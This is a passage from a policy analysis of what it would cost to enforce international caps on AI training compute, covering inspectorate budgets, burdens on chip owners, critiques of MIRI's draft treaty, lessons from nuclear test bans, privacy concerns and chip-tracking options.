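| 10^22 FLOP | 1–11 million | 1.1–11 million | 100%, plus gaming cards | 12,000–66,000 | $8.4–46 billion |

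Almost none of these owners have ever trained a large model. Even above 10^23, there were probably only around 120 known developers in mid-2025.

Lowering the cap 10,000-fold, from 10^26 to 10^22, raises the inspectorate's cost about 40- to 70-fold. At 10^26, the treaty body would be about one to several times the size of the IAEA's safeguards department. At 10^24, it would need at least 24 times as many inspectors as the IAEA has now. Even so, $13 billion a year is small compared with the roughly $380 billion a year that 16 million H100s would earn at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

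The cost rises unevenly as the cap is lowered. The first jump comes between 10^26 and 10^25, where the cost grows four- to fifteenfold, mostly because inspectors can no longer rely on occasional visits to a large site. Satellites also stop being much help around that level, so governments would have to compensate with customs checks, informants and police work, whose costs are not included in the table.

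The cost of routine inspection barely changes as the cap is lowered from 10^24 to 10^23. Inspectors are already on site day and night at every large facility, so a lower cap gives them little more to do there, provided that chips keep automatic records. The second jump in cost comes at 10^22, when enforcement extends to private homes and search visits make up between two-fifths and seven-tenths of the work.

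Setting up the system costs more as the cap falls, even where the yearly cost stays the same, because somebody has to visit each small cluster before its owner moves the chips. At the IAEA's cost per visit, visiting every site above the limit once would cost about $0.3 to $0.4 billion with a cap of 10^25, $1.3 to $3.4 billion at 10^24 and $6 to $27 billion at 10^23. Local officials could probably make the visits for much less, since they would not have to travel far or stay for four days, but rival governments would then have to trust them.

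This spending also provides less certainty at lower caps. Search visits to 5% of sites might deter owners who have a business to lose, but they would miss most deliberately hidden clusters. At a cap of 10^22, visiting every site each year, homes included, would cost a treaty body between $70 billion and $650 billion for the visits alone, and it would still miss any chips kept elsewhere.

### What moves the estimate most

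For caps from 10^26 to 10^24, the estimated cost depends mainly on how many inspectors each facility needs. Switching between the two versions of the Pareto distribution changes the number of facilities by at most about 40%, while the staffing assumption changes the cost by a factor of ten at 10^26 and a factor of two at 10^24.

Better technology could change the cost much more. If chips kept records that no owner could falsify, and inspectors needed to visit only as often as the IAEA does, the cost at 10^24 would fall from $4.6–13 billion to about $250–420 million, which is within today's range for a cap of 10^26. Most of the extra cost of a strict cap at declared sites therefore comes from lacking trustworthy automatic records. These savings don't account for the cost of developing such chips and replacing old ones.

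The treaty body could also save money by concentrating inspections, as the IAEA does, on the sites that could break the cap fastest. If it kept inspectors around the clock only at facilities with at least 10,000 chips, and staffed the others as it would under a cap of 10^26, enforcing a cap of 10^24 would cost about $1.6 to $5.8 billion. But a site with just under 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in little more than a day, while no inspectors were there.

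Resident inspectors would travel less than the IAEA's and would not need laboratories for nuclear samples. If each cost no more than an average member of the IAEA's safeguards staff, about $220,000 a year, every figure in the last column would fall by about two-thirds. Growth in the stock of chips would raise the figures, and could roughly double the number of facilities during 2026.

At 10^22, the cost estimate depends most on the guess about gaming cards, which accounts for most of the difference between $8.4 billion and $46 billion. Visiting 1% or 20% of homes instead of 5% would change the result just as much.

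Restrictions on research would add a cost that depends little on the level of the cap. Questioning 10,000 researchers twice a year would take 100 interviewers, who would cost about $70 million at the same rate per person. That would add a lot to the cost of the cheapest version of a 10^26 cap but a trivial amount at 10^24.

### Costs to owners and users

The inspectorate's budget excludes the rules' cost to everyone else. *The role of compute thresholds* argues that a compute threshold lets regulators single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. Whether that holds for a cap depends on its level. The next table shows the value of the smallest cluster above each limit, at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. It also shows the rental income owners would lose if moving small clusters put each chip out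 of use for a month.

| Training-compute cap | Value of the smallest cluster above the limit | Chips to move, in H100-equivalents | Value of a month's lost use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | None | – |
| 10^25 FLOP | $5 million | 1.1–2.0 million | $2.2–4 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | $500,000 | 1.9–4.1 million | $3.8–8.2 billion |
| 10^23 FLOP | $50,000 | 2.3–5.8 million | $4.6–12 billion |
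| 10^22 FLOP | One gaming card | 2.4–6.1 million | $4.8–12 billion |

The claim is right at 10^26, because anyone who owns $50 million worth of chips acquired them deliberately. It still mostly holds at 10^25 but fails at 10^24, where a university department with three eight-chip servers would lose about $48,000 worth of computing during a month's move to a shared facility. The table leaves out the cost of the new buildings, which could easily exceed the value of the lost month of computing.

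Paperwork would cost much less than moving. If registration took each site 40 hours a year at $100 an hour, the total under a cap of 10^24 would be between $84 million and $224 million a year.

Idle chips would be by far the largest expense. Owners would lose about $3.8 billion a year in rental income for every 1% of the world's AI chips they had to switch off. If inspectors could not verify what a tenth of the chips were doing and ordered them shut down, owners would lose $38 billion a year, about three times the highest estimate for the whole inspectorate under a 10^24 cap. These figures use today's rental price, which would probably change under a treaty. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, while a widespread shutdown would reduce supply and raise the price of using existing AI models.

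For owners, verification methods that let chips keep running are worth paying for even if expensive. But a treaty body with a tight budget might prefer shutdowns, which are cheap to check and leave owners with the cost of the lost computing.

The MIRI draft's monitored band would burden small developers more than its cap would, because inspectors have to visit and approve each run in the band. At the IAEA's average cost, one visit would cost six to eight times as much as the computing for the smallest run in the band, but only 6 to 8% as much as the computing for a run at 10^24 FLOP. A few hundred visits a year would cost the treaty body less than $50 million, so it could afford not to charge for them. Developers would still have to wait for approval, and a university team with a $10,000 experiment might stay below the band to avoid the delay.

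At a cap of 10^22, registering a gaming card might take a household an hour and cost nothing, but inspectors who visited 5% of owners each year would still have to enter 50,000 to 500,000 homes and offices. In many countries, they would need a warrant or the owner's consent for each visit.

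## Whether to set the cap where it can be enforced

A treaty designer could avoid most of this burden, and every visit to a private home, by choosing a higher cap. MIRI accepts that a higher cap would be easier to monitor, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. But MIRI gives more weight to the risk of setting the cap too high. It compares the choice to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, where the driver should brake hard.

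One commenter on MIRI's post argued that enforceability should be a central consideration. The commenter thinks someone might be able to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours and a gaming card in three to six days. The commenter considers policing computation on that scale hopelessly impractical and wants a plan that doesn't depend on it.

The possibility that 10^20 FLOP would be enough for superintelligence is a poor argument for a higher cap. In that case, a cap of 10^26 would be easier to enforce but would not prevent superintelligence. Governments would have to stop anyone from discovering how to build it, which is the purpose of MIRI's proposed limits on research. Enforceability matters more if danger begins at, say, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and the cap's designers are deciding how far below that to set it.

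### A limit of 64 chips

Another reader of the MIRI draft thought the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters too low. The reader took the largest current training run to be 5 × 10^26 FLOP and assumed that better methods might cut this tenfold. An unmonitored cluster should then need about 50 years, or 1.58 × 10^9 seconds, to reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip:

5 × 10^25 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 1.58 × 10^9) ≈ 63 chips

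The reader rounded this to 64. MIRI replied that most of the disagreement comes from the starting figure, which is 500 times MIRI's own cap. It added that the calculation should assume 8-bit arithmetic, which would double each chip's speed and so halve the limit to about 32.

The tenfold allowance for better methods is also small for a 50-year treaty. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, developers would use up the allowance in about two years. The 64-chip limit therefore relies on research restrictions as much as MIRI's limit does.

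On the Pareto figures used earlier, about 8,000 to 16,000 sites would exceed a limit of 64 chips, compared with 21,000 to 56,000 for a limit of 16. But satellites would not detect a cluster of 64 chips either, since it needs only about 90 kilowatts. Such a cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months.

### Thresholds as filters

Other writers want compute thresholds to spare most developers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models worth examining, then choose most safeguards after testing what each model can do. *The role of compute thresholds* likewise describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

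A cap departs from this advice, because it bans a model on compute alone before anyone has tested it. MIRI's reason is that testing may come too late. Heim and Koessler allow precautionary measures based on compute, but want regulators to be able to remove them if they prove unnecessary. That would be difficult with a cap, since nobody could lawfully train models above it to test whether it was too strict.

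The same trend can justify raising or lowering a threshold. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, less wealthy organisations can reach any given level of compute. Heim and Koessler see a case for lowering the threshold, because models trained with that compute become more capable, and a case for raising it, because oversight becomes more costly and many of the models covered may turn out to be harmless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Puri on the same conflict. Models far below current thresholds can be dangerous, but lowering thresholds enough to catch them would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

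### How high an enforceable cap would be

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a measure stops working. For finding hidden data centres, they put it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the owner does not try to hide the site. Part of their evidence is a test of Joshua Clymer's software for finding data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

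Under the two-year rule, 10,000 H100s correspond to a cap of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Of the four drafts compared earlier, only the two with bans at 10^27 FLOP are above that. If owners try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Because 100,000 chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in four months, a designer who insisted on certainty that the cap could be enforced would have to reject all four drafts.

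That standard is probably too strict. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide. The designer has to decide what chance of missing a breach to accept.

### Whether partial enforcement is worth having

MIRI itself acknowledges that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Someone might conclude that a rule inspectors cannot fully enforce is worthless, or worse, because honest parties obey it while cheats get ahead. Whether this is right depends on what the cheat stands to gain. Suppose a party gains G from an undetected breach and loses L if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. Cheating does not pay if:

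p > G ÷ (G + L)

A chance of being caught above 10% would deter a company that would lose nine times as much if caught as it could gain by cheating. If a government could instead gain nine times as much as it could lose, the chance would have to exceed 90%. Weak enforcement could therefore restrain most companies and universities without deterring the most determined government.

A party's beliefs also affect how much it expects to gain from cheating. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that agreed would have no reason to build it secretly. Governments that don't share this belief would be more tempted, and Scher and colleagues expect some countries to join reluctantly because of American and Chinese influence. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access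 could still detect and deter dangerous projects in countries that stay outside the agreement.

A low cap can also be useful even if inspectors miss small breaches of it. Suppose models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. If the cap is also 10^26, developers may train right up to it, and even a slight breach could be disastrous. If the cap is 10^24, a model secretly trained with twice the permitted compute would still have used less than DeepSeek-V3. To reach the danger level, a developer would have to exceed the cap a hundredfold, which would take about 1,600 H100s, worth some $50 million, running for two years. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding that many chips, and an undeclared cluster of that size would be illegal. Under a cap of 10^26, the two-year rule would allow the same cluster to go unmonitored.

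This margin shrinks as methods improve. A hundredfold margin would last about four years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and two years if it fell tenfold. Small breaches that produce no dangerous model could also destroy the treaty, because the United States or China might leave if it believed the other was cheating routinely.

### Lessons from nuclear test bans

Negotiators faced a similar choice over nuclear testing. In the early 1960s the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to help distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests.

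The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the signatories went on developing weapons through underground tests. France and China did not sign, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A cap set only where inspectors could easily enforce it might similarly stop the largest training runs while developers continued with smaller runs and better methods.

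The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests was hard to check because each side could only roughly estimate the size of the other's explosions. In the 1980s the United States charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Later analysis attributed much of the apparent excess to differences in the rock beneath the two countries' test sites. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better verification, including measurements at the test sites. Inspectors who could measure training compute only roughly might likewise suspect a country that had kept to the cap.

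The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first, which had a yield of about a kiloton or less. Even with good detection, the treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

Governments could tighten the rules on nuclear testing over three decades partly because seismologists became better at detecting small explosions. An AI treaty could likewise begin with a high cap and lower it as verification improved. But waiting is riskier for AI, because better training methods would let a cheater train an equally capable model on fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

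### Where privacy limits the cap

Some caps might be unacceptable even if inspectors could enforce them. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable whether or not it worked. Their objection rules out a cap of 10^22 FLOP, which would bring a single gaming card into scope on the hardware figures given earlier, and it makes a cap of 10^23 FLOP doubtful.

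The research restrictions meant to avoid such a low cap would also reduce privacy. Besides interviewing researchers, officials could monitor where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. These measures would affect far fewer people than inspecting home computers, but would intrude further into their working lives.

People worried about abuse of power may object to much higher caps. Scher and colleagues' draft would combine a cap of 10^24 with central data centres, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers, and they acknowledge that governments could misuse all three measures. For example, a government could use its knowledge of who owns computing power to pressure critics, or refuse to approve training runs by a company it disliked. Inspectors might also see personal or medical records in training data, although the draft requires access logs and safeguards against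 copying.

Scher and colleagues reply that shared international control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance. This shows that governments can acquire such powers, but it is little reason to feel safer about giving them more. Shared control might also protect governments better than it protects individuals. The United States and China could each veto the other's proposals, but neither would have a strong reason to defend the other's dissidents.

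A higher cap would subject far fewer people to these powers. On the earlier estimates, fewer than a thousand owners would have to register clusters under a cap of 10^26, compared with thousands or tens of thousands under a cap of 10^24.

### Lowering the burden without raising the cap

A treaty body could keep a low cap and watch some sites less closely than others. The MIRI draft allows the body to vary its methods according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Former training centres might have resident inspectors, while a centre used for weather forecasting might have only occasional visits. This would save money, but inspectors would be less likely to stop a breach at a lightly watched site. Scher and colleagues also warn that countries may see different rules for different sites as unfair.

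Exemptions for narrow uses, such as the one in the draft for medical technology, would help developers more than inspectors. Inspectors would have to check that an exempt model was as narrow as its developer claimed, which means judging its purpose as well as counting the operations used to train it. An exemption for medicine might also cover dangerous biological models.

Chips that report their own activity would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. MIRI describes a design in which a second computer attached to the chip monitors it. The monitor would have to resist tampering, but it might be easier to make than an advanced AI chip because its work would be less demanding. Such devices could remove most of the extra enforcement burden of a low cap at declared sites. However, *Hardware-Level Governance* finds that hardware mechanisms are not yet ready for treaty verification. Owners would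 also have to accept a device that reports to foreign governments, and the device would not reveal chips that are already hidden.

The most drastic option is to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a feasible fallback if inspectors cannot track new chips, because so few factories make them. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue, since new chips could run existing models for permitted uses. If production stopped, inspectors would still have to check that the factories were making only other kinds of chip. As a compromise, the draft would let the Executive Council limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth.

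If governments also destroyed existing chips and dismantled the factories, a country that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI industry. Other countries would have far more time to respond, but everyone would lose the AI that depends on those chips.

Halting chip production would, on its own, take a long time to help enforce a low cap. Suppose someone holds 100,000 smuggled H100s, and 30% of those still working fail each year. After about six years, too few would remain for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, but enough would remain for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP until about year 19.
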